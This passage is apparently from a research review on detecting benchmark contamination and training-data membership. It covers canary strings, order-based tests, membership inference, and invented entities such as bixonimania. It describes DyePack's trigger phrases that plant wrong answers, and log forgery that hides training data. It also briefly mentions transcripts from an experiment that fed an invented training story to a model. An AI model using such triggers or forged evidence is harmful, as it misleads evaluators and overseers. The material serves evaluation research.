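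*Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a forum post, lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as models that can recite the canary string. A model that can recite the string was trained on some document that contains it, but that document may not be a benchmark file, because the string also appears in blog posts about evaluation and in other benchmarks whose makers copied it. Asking a model to reproduce the benchmark's tasks gives stronger evidence that it was trained on the benchmark files. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays a test of 19 tasks in which the base version of GPT-4 perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four.

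A model that can't recite a benchmark's canary string may still have trained on the benchmark. The string may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to memorise it, or the developer may have removed files containing the string but kept copies of the questions without it. According to the forum post, Google filters for the text of benchmark questions rather than for canary strings. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini defends this as the stronger method because it also catches questions quoted without the string. If that is right, a model that can recite the string could have trained on fewer of the benchmark's questions than one that can't.

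#### The order of the questions

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found that the existing order of questions in many benchmark files can help show whether a model has trained on them. The order is usually arbitrary, so a model has no reason to prefer it to any other unless it has trained on the file, in which case it may have memorised which question follows which.

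In the simplest form of the test, the examiner computes the probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order, then does the same for many random shuffles. The p-value, which is the chance of so good a result from a model that never saw the file, is

p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If none of 99 shuffles beats the published order, p is 0.01. This is the rank test for canaries again, with the order as the secret. To reach a p-value of one in a hundred billion the examiner would need about a hundred billion shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also devised a cheaper version. They cut the file into about 50 pieces, shuffle the questions within each, and compute for each piece

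s = ln P(published order) − average of ln P(shuffled orders)

If the model never saw the file, s is zero on average. A t-test then checks whether the average of s across the pieces differs from zero. This version assumes that the questions are independent, and its error rate is exact only in the limit of large samples.

To measure the test's sensitivity, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten benchmarks, most of them cut to about 1,000 questions. They inserted each benchmark between 1 and 100 times. The test detected every benchmark that appeared at least 10 times, with p-values close to zero, and sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. They then tested four public models and found little sign of widespread contamination.

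Such a negative result is decent evidence that the training data does not contain many intact copies of the file, but it is hardly evidence against anything else. If a developer shuffles the questions, or a web crawler collects them from separate pages, the model can learn every answer without learning the order of the questions. Oren and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee detection in general. A developer could hide an encrypted copy of the test in the model's parameters, and an examiner with full access to those parameters would have almost no chance of finding it.

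Positive results also need care, because the guarantee holds only if the published order is arbitrary. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to open models at a strict threshold of 0.001 and flagged all of them except the base version of Gemma. One of the flagged datasets was XQuAD, which asks several questions about each paragraph and lists them together. A model that was never trained on XQuAD could well assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one, so some of this apparent contamination may come from the dataset's layout. Anyone publishing a new benchmark can avoid the problem by shuffling the questions once beforehand, as Oren and colleagues did with their ten.

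#### Planted wrong answers

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) marks multiple-choice tests to detect whether a model has trained on them, much as banks hide dye packs among banknotes to mark stolen money. It adds a trigger phrase, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!", to some of the questions and randomly chooses one option as the "correct" answer to every question with that phrase. A model that trains on the published test learns to pick that option when the phrase appears. This check requires only the model's answers, whereas the ordering test requires its probabilities.

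A marker counts as activated if the planted option is the model's most frequent answer to the questions with that trigger. When there are K options, a clean model activates any one marker with probability 1/K, because the draw was random. With ten options that is a 10 percent risk of a false accusation, so Cheng and colleagues use several markers, each with its own draw. For B markers, the chance that a clean model activates at least t of them is

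P(at least t) = sum over i from t to B of C(B, i) × (1/K)^i × (1 − 1/K)^(B−i)

where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i markers out of B. With eight markers and ten options, a clean model activates seven or more about once in 1.4 million draws.

They further trained five open models for one pass over marked versions of two multiple-choice benchmarks. With eight markers, every contaminated model activated at least seven, and no clean model activated more than one. The method is slightly less reliable for free-form answers, where the marker is a stock opening phrase. In that setting, Llama 2 activated only four of the eight markers after training on the marked data.

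A model that activates no markers is probably uncontaminated if the only other possibility is that its developer trained it directly on the test, as in this experiment. The result is weaker evidence when the test was one file among billions of pages, or when the developer took steps to remove such markers. Cheng and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee detection of every contaminated model. It also cannot check benchmarks already in circulation, and the marked questions, a tenth of the test in their experiments, cannot be used for scoring because their answers are wrong.

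#### After reinforcement learning

Developers now put most leading models through long reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers to a problem and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether contamination can still be detected after reinforcement learning. They used the same design as with the composers, splitting each of six benchmarks at random, training a seven-billion-parameter model on one half with worked solutions from a stronger model, and holding back the other half for comparison.

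The contamination raised the average score from 38.4 to 47.2 percent. At first, three simple detection methods gave a random question from the trained half a higher score than one from the other half about 73 percent of the time, and a method that compares the model with a reference model did so 89 percent of the time. Guessing at random would give 50 percent.

Wang and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning on clean problems. Detection got worse for all ten methods, and kept getting worse as training continued. The contaminated model kept a smaller advantage, scoring 45.6 percent against 40.5 percent for a model that had gone through the same stages on clean data. Reinforcement learning had made the model more confident on both halves, which closed the gap in probability that most detectors rely on. Wang and colleagues trace the effect to a common component of these algorithms that limits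 how far any one update can move the model. When they added that component to a method that lacked it, the gap closed for that method too.

Contamination at the end of training was even harder to detect. Training a finished reasoning model on benchmark questions with worked solutions raised its scores a great deal, yet nearly all the detectors did little better than chance. The model had also become confident on the unseen half of the questions, since they resembled the ones it had trained on. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) tests for a related effect, in which training on reworded copies of some benchmark items improves performance on others from the same benchmark.

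So a clean result from one of these detectors means very little for a current reasoning model. Random facts are in principle more reliable. Practice on one half of a mathematics benchmark can help with the other half, but practice on the planted composers can't teach a model the towns of the withheld ones, so a model that has learned the planted towns will still answer better about those composers. DyePack's markers could be less reliable, since they depend on the model giving wrong answers and reinforcement learning usually rewards right ones.

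### How inventions reach later models

All these tests cover only existing training data. An entity that is absent now may be in next year's data, and bixonimania shows how fast this can happen.

Osmanovic Thunström's team planted very little. They first published a post titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?" on the blogging site Medium on 16 March 2024. A second post followed, then two preprints, on 26 April and 6 May. The name given for the lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and one of the preprints stated that the entire paper was made up.

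Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* gives examples of chatbots' answers from April 2024. It draws on a report by Chris Stokel-Walker in Nature on 7 April 2026. Microsoft's Copilot called the invented disease, bixonimania, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms fitted. Some answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions that mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light.

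On 27 November 2024, the journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in Mullana, India. The study found that patients with darker circles spent more time in front of screens. In discussing this finding, the paper described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cited a source for it. Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. By then, as Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, the citation had made the disease look more real to the chatbots.

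She had expected the invention to reach chatbots through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. But Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were repeating the name within about six weeks of the first blog post, and developers normally take months to collect data, train a model and release it. Copilot was also built on Microsoft's search engine. At least some of these chatbots therefore probably looked bixonimania up. By 2025 training could have contributed too, but nobody outside the companies can say how much without access to their data.

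Training and live search matter differently for a certificate because training changes what the model knows, while search changes only what the chatbot can find. With search turned off, the same model might know nothing about the entity. Users often can't tell whether a chatbot has searched. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they*, chatbots search for some queries but not others, by rules that the companies don't disclose. An evaluator can separate the two routes by turning search off, or by running a model with downloadable parameters on an offline machine. Dates can also show whether a chatbot searched. If a model whose training ended before 16 March 2024 describes bixonimania in detail, it must have looked the disease up.

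Revealing that bixonimania was a hoax did not make it usable again as a test item. The invented disease now has its own Wikipedia article, and several chatbots began to correct their answers after Nature's report. A chatbot that correctly calls bixonimania a hoax shows that it has had access to information about the disease.

Published AI research can enter training data in the same way. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the document released with the model, describes an early version that sometimes treated details from a published experiment as fact. In that experiment, researchers told an earlier Claude model an invented story about its training, involving a chicken producer called Jones Foods, and put the transcripts online. The transcripts then got into the new model's training data, and the early version sometimes brought up Jones Foods unprompted.

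Some developers deliberately add fictional entries to training data. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a family of open French and English models, describes mixing in 130 fabricated knowledge entries from another team's dataset for later studies of how misinformation spreads. The entries can no longer serve as withheld entities for those models, but other researchers can use them as planted ones because the developers documented the addition. The developers also release their training datasets, so anyone who trains on that data without reading the report may unknowingly plant the same entries.

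### Sealing, renewing and retiring a test set

The simplest protection is for the team to publish its method and scores but keep the invented composers secret. Outsiders then have to trust that the towns were random, that the names were new, and that nobody dropped the composers who gave awkward results. Before the test, the team can publish a cryptographic hash of the file that lists the composers. The hash is a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the file. An auditor can use it later to confirm that the list is the original one, but has to see the list to do so.

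Testing a model can also leak the invented names into training data. To question a commercial model, the team has to send the names to the developer's servers, and some developers train on users' conversations. The team can keep the correct birthplaces private by scoring the answers on its own machine, but the developer still has the names and the model's replies. If a model fabricates Graz as Kessavel's birthplace and the exchange ends up in training data, a later model may give the same answer because it learned it from that exchange.

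Another approach is to make new entities for every test. Jung and Gonen built their generator partly so that new names could replace old ones that had entered training data. This has an advantage over keeping entities secret because it relies on timing. If a program invents a composer after a developer has finished training a model, the training data can't have included text about that composer, whatever the developer collected. No search is then needed to establish the second premise, and the only risk to the first is a coincidence of names.

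Batches of invented names may be hard to compare, because one may be easier to recognise as fake than the next. When Jung and Gonen asked people to rate their invented entities, the raters found them as plausible as rare real ones but less specific. A generator's output can drift in such qualities. Only the withheld composers can be replaced, because the planted ones had to exist before training. A new withheld composer is a fair match for the planted ones only if it comes from the same generator, with the same settings and the same list of towns.

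A team that wants others to use its list can publish it with an expiry date and restrict it to models whose training data end before that day. For bixonimania the date would be 16 March 2024. Setting a date takes almost no work, but developers don't always disclose when their data end, later rounds of training can add newer text, and a chatbot with live search has no end date. The list also can't be used to compare old models with new ones, which is what many people want a benchmark for. To make that comparison, the team has to run the old models again on each new batch of invented entities, which is possible only while developers keep those models available.

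## Membership inference when the training data cannot be seen

The tests for contaminated benchmarks depend on an arbitrary order of questions or on marks planted beforehand, and most texts have neither. With an ordinary news article, or a withheld composer's biography that may have leaked, an outsider can only look at how the model behaves on the text. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Researchers call a text in the training data a member, and they call the methods attacks because they first used them to find out whether models leak private records. A reliable attack would let an evaluator check whether a commercial model meets the second premise of the certificate, that no text about the composer entered the training data.

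### How the attacks work

The simplest attack reports membership if the model's loss on the text falls below a threshold. Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so most other attacks try to correct for this.

One correction divides the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib, a standard program. Repetitive text compresses well and is easy to predict, so dividing by the compressed size keeps it from looking like a member merely because it is repetitive.

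Another attack, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the K percent of tokens (often 20 percent) to which the model gave the lowest probability. It leaves out the easier tokens because any competent model can predict most of "was born in", whether or not it was trained on Kessavel's biography. A text the model has never seen usually contains a few tokens to which it gives very low probability, and training on the text should raise those probabilities.

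Min-K%++ first adjusts each token's score for what the model expected at that point:

z = (ln p − μ) / σ

Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the model gives Kessavel's town 1 percent. If it gives 90 percent to Vienna and 1 percent to each of ten other towns, including the right one, z is about −3. If it spreads its probability almost evenly over 100 towns, z is near zero, because no town is much more likely than the right one. The attack then averages the lowest K percent of these scores.

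A reference model offers a more direct correction. The attacker subtracts its loss on the text from the target model's loss, which removes whatever makes the text easy for both. The likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, does this with many reference models. The attacker trains some with the text and some without it, records each one's loss on the text, and fits one bell curve to each group. Then

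likelihood ratio = height of the "with" curve / height of the "without" curve

where both heights are taken at the target model's loss. If the losses average 2.9 with the text and 3.1 without it, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, a target loss of 2.95 gives a ratio of about 2.7 in favour of membership. This comes close to the comparison that defines the no-trace sense of ignorance, but it is expensive. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) notes that reliable estimates typically take dozens of models trained under the same conditions as the target.

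### Results near chance

Researchers usually summarise an attack by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on the Pythia models, which have 160 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile. They took members from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its test portion, and cut each text to at most 200 words. No attack had an AUC above 0.6 on any source except code from GitHub. On the Pile as a whole, AUCs for the largest model ranged from 0.511 to 0.558, and the reference-model attack scored highest.

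The paper gives two explanations for the attacks' poor performance. One is that developers train language models on enormous datasets and go through them about once, so a single text has little effect. In line with this, the attacks did better on models that had made several passes over their data. The other is that the boundary between members and non-members is vague. On average, 32.5 percent of the seven-word sequences in a held-out Wikipedia passage also appeared in the training data, as did 39.3 percent of those in a held-out arXiv paper.

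Duan and colleagues also changed a few tokens in texts from the training data. The attacks then classified the altered texts as non-members, often more confidently than they did real non-members. This is a serious defect in a test for ignorance, because a model trained on a composer's biography may know where the composer was born even if the tested version differs by a few words. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target" for the same reason.

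Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, found a flaw in Duan and colleagues' benchmark. To reduce overlap, Duan and colleagues had removed held-out passages that resembled the training data, but they could not clean both portions together, so the training and held-out passages differed slightly. On some of the resulting sets, a classifier that only counted words, without using the model, reached an AUC of up to 0.86. Wang, Wang and colleagues avoided this by testing models partway through training. Because the Pythia developers had shuffled the data, the texts a model had already trained on and those still to come were effectively random samples from the same source. Word-counting classifiers could not tell the two groups apart, and none of six attacks did significantly better than chance on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

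### Stronger attacks and pooled evidence

These failures could have meant that training on a text once leaves no trace, or only that attacks that use little compute can't find it. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They ran the likelihood-ratio attack on targets of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, with 128 reference models per target. When they trained the targets as usual, with one pass over a dataset suited to the model's size, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. Ten passes raised it to 0.797 for one of the smaller models.

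Training therefore leaves a trace, and the best-equipped attacker can detect some of it. But the attack's decision on an individual text was often close to a coin flip, and could change with the random seed used in training. A trace also did not mean that the model could recite the text. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked highest, 713 had been in the training data, but an attacker would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of getting the model to produce even the easiest of them.

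Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the trace more precisely. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo 2 models and the order in which it used that data. Banaei and colleagues prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and used a coin flip to choose which document of each pair went into the training data. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for the one-billion-parameter model. The institute's own model, trained on the same data apart from these substitutions, served as the reference.

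For their main results, they used 4,832 pairs of new documents and inserted one document from each pair into the training data once. Training on a document made each of its tokens about 2 percent more probable on average, relative to its partner. The inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85 percent of pairs. Attacks that did not use the reference model did only slightly better than chance, with AUCs between 0.517 and 0.527 for loss, zlib and Min-K% and 0.559 for Min-K%++. Comparison with the reference model had an AUC of 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1 percent it detected only 3.8 percent of the documents that were in the data. Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its noise raised that to 8.8 percent.

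Even a false positive rate of 1 percent is high when few of the candidate documents are members. If 1 document in 500 were a member, more than 99 percent of the documents that the first version of the test flagged would be false alarms. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) similarly reports that positive results from the likelihood-ratio attack become much less trustworthy when members are rare and the target model generalises well.

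#### Many documents at once

A membership signal that is weak in one document can become clear when combined across many. Dataset inference, developed by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, tests whether a developer trained on a whole collection. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues adapted it to texts of any length in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024). They cut each text into pieces that fit the model's context window and computed ten membership scores for each piece, including loss, zlib and several versions of Min-K%. They combined the ten scores into one with a simple formula, fitted beforehand to 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members, then used a statistical test to compare the pieces' combined scores with those of known non-members.

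For arXiv papers and a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.501 for a sentence, 0.528 for a paragraph, 0.697 for a whole paper and 0.943 for a collection of 500 papers. The gain from using more text varied by source. The AUC was 0.844 for collections of 500 Wikipedia articles and 0.709 for collections of Hacker News discussions, though the Hacker News result had a very wide margin of error.

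The experiment with matched pairs shows why pooling works. In it, the average difference between an inserted document and its partner was 0.71 standard deviations. Averaging n pairs divides the noise by the square root of n. To detect training 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the test needs roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.71² ≈ 12.3

which rounds up to 13 pairs. The first number in the brackets sets the false alarm rate and the second the detection rate.

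#### Attacks that need only text

All the attacks described so far require the model's probabilities, which many commercial developers don't disclose. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, used only the model's written answers. They gave the model the first half of a text and asked it to continue, usually 50 times. They then calculated how much of the real second half consisted of word sequences that also appeared in each continuation. A high maximum or average score across the continuations suggested that the text was in the training data.

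This attack had an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.83 for GPT-4o on a set of Wikipedia articles, with articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 1 March 2024 as non-members. Hallinan and colleagues also made a harder set by pairing old and new versions of the same articles, so both groups covered the same topics. The AUC fell to 0.57 for GPT-4 and 0.55 for GPT-4o. Most of the apparent success on the first set may have come from differences between the articles. However, the new versions also share some wording with the old ones, which makes the second set hard for any attack.

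### Why outsiders cannot bound the false positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that better attacks would not solve this problem. They consider an owner who wants to convince a judge that a developer trained on a text x. The owner has to show that the test would be unlikely to accuse a developer who had left x out:

false positive rate = P(the test reports membership, given that the developer trained without x)

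The probability is over all the models the developer might have produced without x. Estimating it directly requires training such models, which an outsider can't do. Owners therefore look for substitutes, and Zhang, Das and colleagues reject three of them.

The most common way to estimate a membership test's false positive rate is to collect texts from after the model's cutoff date, which it can't have trained on, and count how often the test wrongly flags them. But these texts differ from older ones in ways that have nothing to do with training. Wang, Wang and colleagues cite an example from WikiMIA, a benchmark that compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after the start of 2023. Without using the model, a word-counting classifier identified 94.7 percent of the older articles while mislabeling 5 percent of the newer ones. Even if the newer texts were comparable,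 this method would measure how often the test wrongly flags many different texts for one model. The owner of a particular text needs to know how often the test would wrongly flag that text across many models trained without it.

A more careful owner might "debias" the comparison by choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff. One team took arXiv papers from the month before and the month after the cutoff of OpenLLaMA, an open model, and found that simple classifiers couldn't separate them. Zhang, Das and colleagues reply that we can't infer anything about older texts from this result, and that the stated cutoff may be wrong. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges that its training data can include material from after the official date. The method may also miss real cases. A developer whose data end in February 2023 may have last collected arXiv papers a year earlier, so none of the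 supposed members would be in the data. Recent papers have also had little time to be copied around the web, so a model is least likely to have memorised them.

Maini and colleagues suggested a third way, in which an author compares the published version of a text with drafts that nobody else has seen. There are two objections. Authors don't choose the final version at random, and it may be easier to predict because it is more polished. Publishing a text also changes other texts, as in the Harry Potter example. To calculate the false positive rate properly, the author would have to work out what everyone else would have written if a different draft had appeared, and then train a model on that. Some authors suing OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but a model could have learned to do that from the books' Wikipedia pages.

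Zhang, Das and colleagues do accept some kinds of proof. One is the rank test for randomly drawn canaries. Another is a watermark, where the owner uses a secret random key to favour certain words throughout a text and later looks for the same preference in the model's output. The third is extraction, where someone gets the model to reproduce a long passage. If all plausible continuations were equally likely beforehand, the false positive rate would be at most about

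number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

For a 50-token passage from a news article, the second number is so large that chance is not a plausible explanation, even though nobody can calculate that number exactly.

### The case for dataset inference

Defenders of dataset inference can argue that critics look at texts that are too short. Puerto and colleagues point out that copyright disputes concern whole documents and collections, where their method works far better. They also avoided the problem with dates by using the Pile's own split between training and held-out data.

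Banaei and colleagues argue from randomised documents that a few dozen documents can support a claim about a corpus, though they consider a claim about a single long document unsafe. The reference model does not have to be an exact counterpart. The exact counterpart required 13 pairs, and a model that the institute had trained on the same data in a different order required 14. An earlier public checkpoint of the model, which an outsider could download, required 87. After the later stages of training that turn a raw model into an assistant, 89 percent of the average difference remained.

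These are good replies to the claim that there is no usable signal. They are weaker against the argument about false positives, because both teams knew which documents were in the training data and had comparable documents that were not. Zhang, Das and colleagues agree that membership inference is sound under those conditions. An outsider testing a commercial model has to find the comparable documents, and adding more documents does not help if they are not comparable.

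Banaei and colleagues' own results show that pooling reduced the noise in their test but not the bias. Most of the text they inserted came from arXiv papers, and training on it also made other arXiv papers easier to predict. Papers they never inserted gained 0.042 per token in log-probability, and being in the data added another 0.023. When they compared 13 of the papers they had not inserted with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange that they had not inserted either, the test wrongly identified the papers as members more than 99.9 percent of the time.

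An owner could avoid the bias by deciding at random which of two similar articles to publish and which to withhold. Few owners have done this with the texts they now want to test. Random selection would still not remove the effect of publication on other texts.

The same effect will probably make the team's 100 withheld biographies of invented composers easier to predict after training on the 100 planted ones, since both groups share a format and a list of towns. A lower loss on the withheld biographies than that of a model trained on neither group is therefore not evidence of a leak. The team needs to check whether the model favours the right towns over the wrong ones.

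### The miss rate

The debate about training data proofs is about false accusations. Someone who wants to certify ignorance has to worry about the opposite error:

miss rate = P(the test reports no membership, given that the developer trained on x)

The false negative rate, which is one minus the sensitivity, is as hard to estimate for a closed model as the false positive rate. Estimating it directly would mean training models like the target with x in the data. Planting a random canary does not help, because the random draw determines only the false positive rate.

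Where researchers can measure the miss rate, it is very high for text that a model saw once. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the plain comparison in Banaei and colleagues' experiment missed 96.2 percent of the inserted documents. A negative result is therefore only 1.03 times as likely for a document outside the training data as for one inside it. An evaluator who started at even odds should be 50.7 percent confident after a negative result that the model had not trained on the document.

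Someone certifying ignorance would accept more false alarms than that threshold gives in order to miss fewer members. As a rough guide, if the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.767 and a miss rate of 5 percent would wrongly flag about 73 percent of the documents that were not in the data. Only about a quarter of the documents not in the data would be certified, even with a nearly perfect reference model, which no outsider has. With an AUC of 0.52, the figure would be between 5 and 6 percent, hardly more than the 5 percent of members certified by mistake.

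The detection rate also varies too much between kinds of text for a rate measured on one kind to apply to another. With a separate threshold for each source, again at 1 percent false positives, the test detected 52 percent of StackExchange posts but 5.5 percent of arXiv papers. Training had affected both about equally, but the papers' scores varied more. A team that wants the miss rate for composers' biographies therefore has to measure it on that kind of text.

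Pooling can support a narrower certificate. Suppose the team fears that its whole file of withheld composers has leaked, and it can compare that file with a second sealed file from the same generator. If the effect were as large as in the experiment with matched pairs and the team had an equally good reference model, it would detect the leak about 99 percent of the time with 30 pairs, at a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. But if only one of the biographies had leaked, its effect would be too small to detect in the average.

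### Refuting a claim by constructing other training data

Developers could in principle settle the question by opening their records, but Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) showed in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* that these records can also mislead. Using small image classifiers, they asked whether a developer who had trained on a certain picture could produce convincing evidence of having trained without it.

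The evidence is a log of the training run, which lists the batch of examples used at each step and the model's parameters at regular points. A verifier can repeat the steps and check that they lead from one set of parameters to the next. To remove a picture from the log, the developer finds every step that used it. For each one, they draw 200 other batches that don't contain the picture, pick the one that would have changed the parameters most similarly, and write it into the log instead. The verifier's results will differ slightly from the recorded parameters, but a verifier has to allow for small differences anyway, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

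Kong and colleagues forged such logs for models with up to 5.75 million parameters, then ran membership attacks on the original models and on those produced by the forged logs. The attack results matched for at least 98.8 percent of pictures of handwritten digits and 87.8 percent of small colour photographs. Kong and colleagues conclude that an accused developer could use a forged log to raise reasonable doubt about a membership claim, no matter how accurate the attack is.

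A developer who had trained a model on Kessavel's biography might be able to produce a log that omits it, so such a log is weaker evidence for a certificate of ignorance than it appears. Kong and colleagues also sketch, but do not test, the reverse trick, in which someone answers a claim of non-membership by adding the example to some of the logged batches. If it works, the same finished model is compatible with training both with and without the example, and examining its parameters can't establish which happened.

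A successful forgery shows that data without the picture could have produced nearly the same model, but it does not prove ignorance in the no-trace sense. The developer chose the replacement batches by looking at the adjustment that the picture had caused, so information about the picture can enter through that choice, much as the damaged copies of a news article taught a model the original. The right comparison is with models that developers train without the picture in the ordinary way, on randomly drawn batches.

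Forging a log fails for examples that are unlike everything else in the data, because no other batch would have the same effect on the parameters. Kong and colleagues prove this for a simple classifier whose other training examples all lack some feature that the disputed one has. Kessavel, a composer with a unique name and a randomly drawn birthplace, is a similar case, since hardly any other text would teach a model to connect him with that town. A developer would probably find it harder to forge a log that omits his biography than one that omits an ordinary news article, but Kong and colleagues did not try the method on language models.

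## Guessing and inferring facts that were never in the data

Even a perfect membership test would not be enough to certify what a model does not know, because a model can name a composer's birthplace correctly without having trained on any text about the composer. The third premise is that the model could not guess or infer the birthplace. A correct guess makes a model look as if it knows a fact that it doesn't. Inference is a different problem, because a model that works out a fact from other texts does know it.

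### Questions about concepts that don't exist

In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families to write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 college subjects. For a direct question, the model invented the concept, four options and the "correct" answer in a single step. For a context question, it first wrote a textbook paragraph about an invented concept and then a question that the paragraph answered. Each model then answered the questions in a fresh session, without the paragraph and with the options shuffled.

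There were 8,840 questions, and random guessing would get 25 percent of them right. Leaving out refusals, the models chose the "correct" option for 54 percent of the direct questions and 86 percent of the context questions. On direct questions they did best when they or a model from their own family had written them. Examiners often correct a score s for a guessing rate g with the formula

share known = (s − g) / (1 − g)

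With g at 25 percent, this formula would imply that the models knew 39 percent of the direct answers and 81 percent of the context answers, although the facts were never in the data.

Zhou and colleagues checked whether simple cues could explain the scores. For most question writers, the right answer to a context question was the longest option more than half the time, so always picking the longest would beat chance but fall well short of 86 percent. The researchers also had four open models rate each option by its perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, without seeing the other options. The least surprising option was right for about a third of the direct questions and about half of the context questions. The researchers had shuffled the options, so a shared habit of putting the right answer in a certain position can't explain the main result. When they kept the writer's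 original order, scores mostly rose, by as much as 10 points for models answering their own direct questions.

Three AI researchers who tried 340 of the questions found no rational basis for most of their answers and did much worse than every model. Most models from before ChatGPT also scored at or barely above chance, including one with 20 billion parameters. Yet the base version of Mistral 7B, which was not trained as an assistant, did about as well as the version that was. Zhou and colleagues therefore suspect that the ability comes from the newer models' training text, much of which is not public.

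A model's inventions also seem to become more predictable the more it writes. When one model wrote five questions in a row, other models answered the later ones correctly more often. They also did better on longer questions, though these may differ from short ones in other ways. An evaluator who tests one language model on facts invented by another can't assume that it will guess right only 25 percent of the time when a question has four options.

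### An imaginary organ

*Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) used an imaginary organ, the Glianorex, to test whether multiple-choice exams measure what language models know about medicine. A physician wrote a short account of the organ's discovery, anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded it into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then used the textbook to write questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The models produced 488 questions in English and translated them into French.

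Two physicians rated a sample of 100 questions as close to perfect in quality. Each also answered the questions without having seen the textbooks and got 27 percent right, about chance level. The language models had not seen the textbooks either, but averaged 63.8 percent.

DeepSeek-V3-0324, a later model from 2025, scored 70.1 percent. When the researchers removed the question and showed it only the four options, it still scored 46.5 percent, so the options alone accounted for nearly half of its advantage over chance. The options it chose were not significantly longer or shorter than the rest, so length was not the clue here. In its written reasoning, the model frequently made up facts about the organ or assumed that the invented diseases behaved like real autoimmune ones, which often led it to wrong answers. It also used exam technique, such as preferring a specific-sounding option when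 the others were generic. Now that text about the Glianorex has been published, a newer model could also score well because that text was in its training data.

Griot and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests may overstate models' medical knowledge because they reward pattern recognition and test-taking skill. Models that scored higher on real licensing questions also tended to score higher on questions about the Glianorex, and one set of scores accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in the other. The team recommends open-ended questions and simulated cases during development, and clinical trials to show whether models benefit patients. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) notes that models sometimes answer medical questions correctly even when key parts of the question are missing.

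The Glianorex scores probably exaggerate how well a model could do by guessing on a real exam, though. Language models wrote the Glianorex questions, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that models are unusually good at guessing what other models have made up. Questions written by people might give a model fewer clues.

### Where the clues come from

A person's name often hints at their nationality and native language. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) tested BERT, an early Google model, on the native languages of French-speaking actors. BERT correctly answered "French" for Jean Marais, but it answered "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, and "Albanian" for Orane Demazis. Its right answer about Marais is therefore poor evidence that it had learned anything about him.

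Newer models can draw quite precise conclusions from a name. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, had a language model recall famous people with the same or a similar name, then took a vote among their nationalities. This method picked the right country out of 99 in 81.7 percent of cases. A model can also guess that an invented drug whose name ends in "-olol" lowers the heart rate, because real drugs with that ending are beta blockers, and that an invented politician named Aethelred probably didn't hold office in the 1990s.

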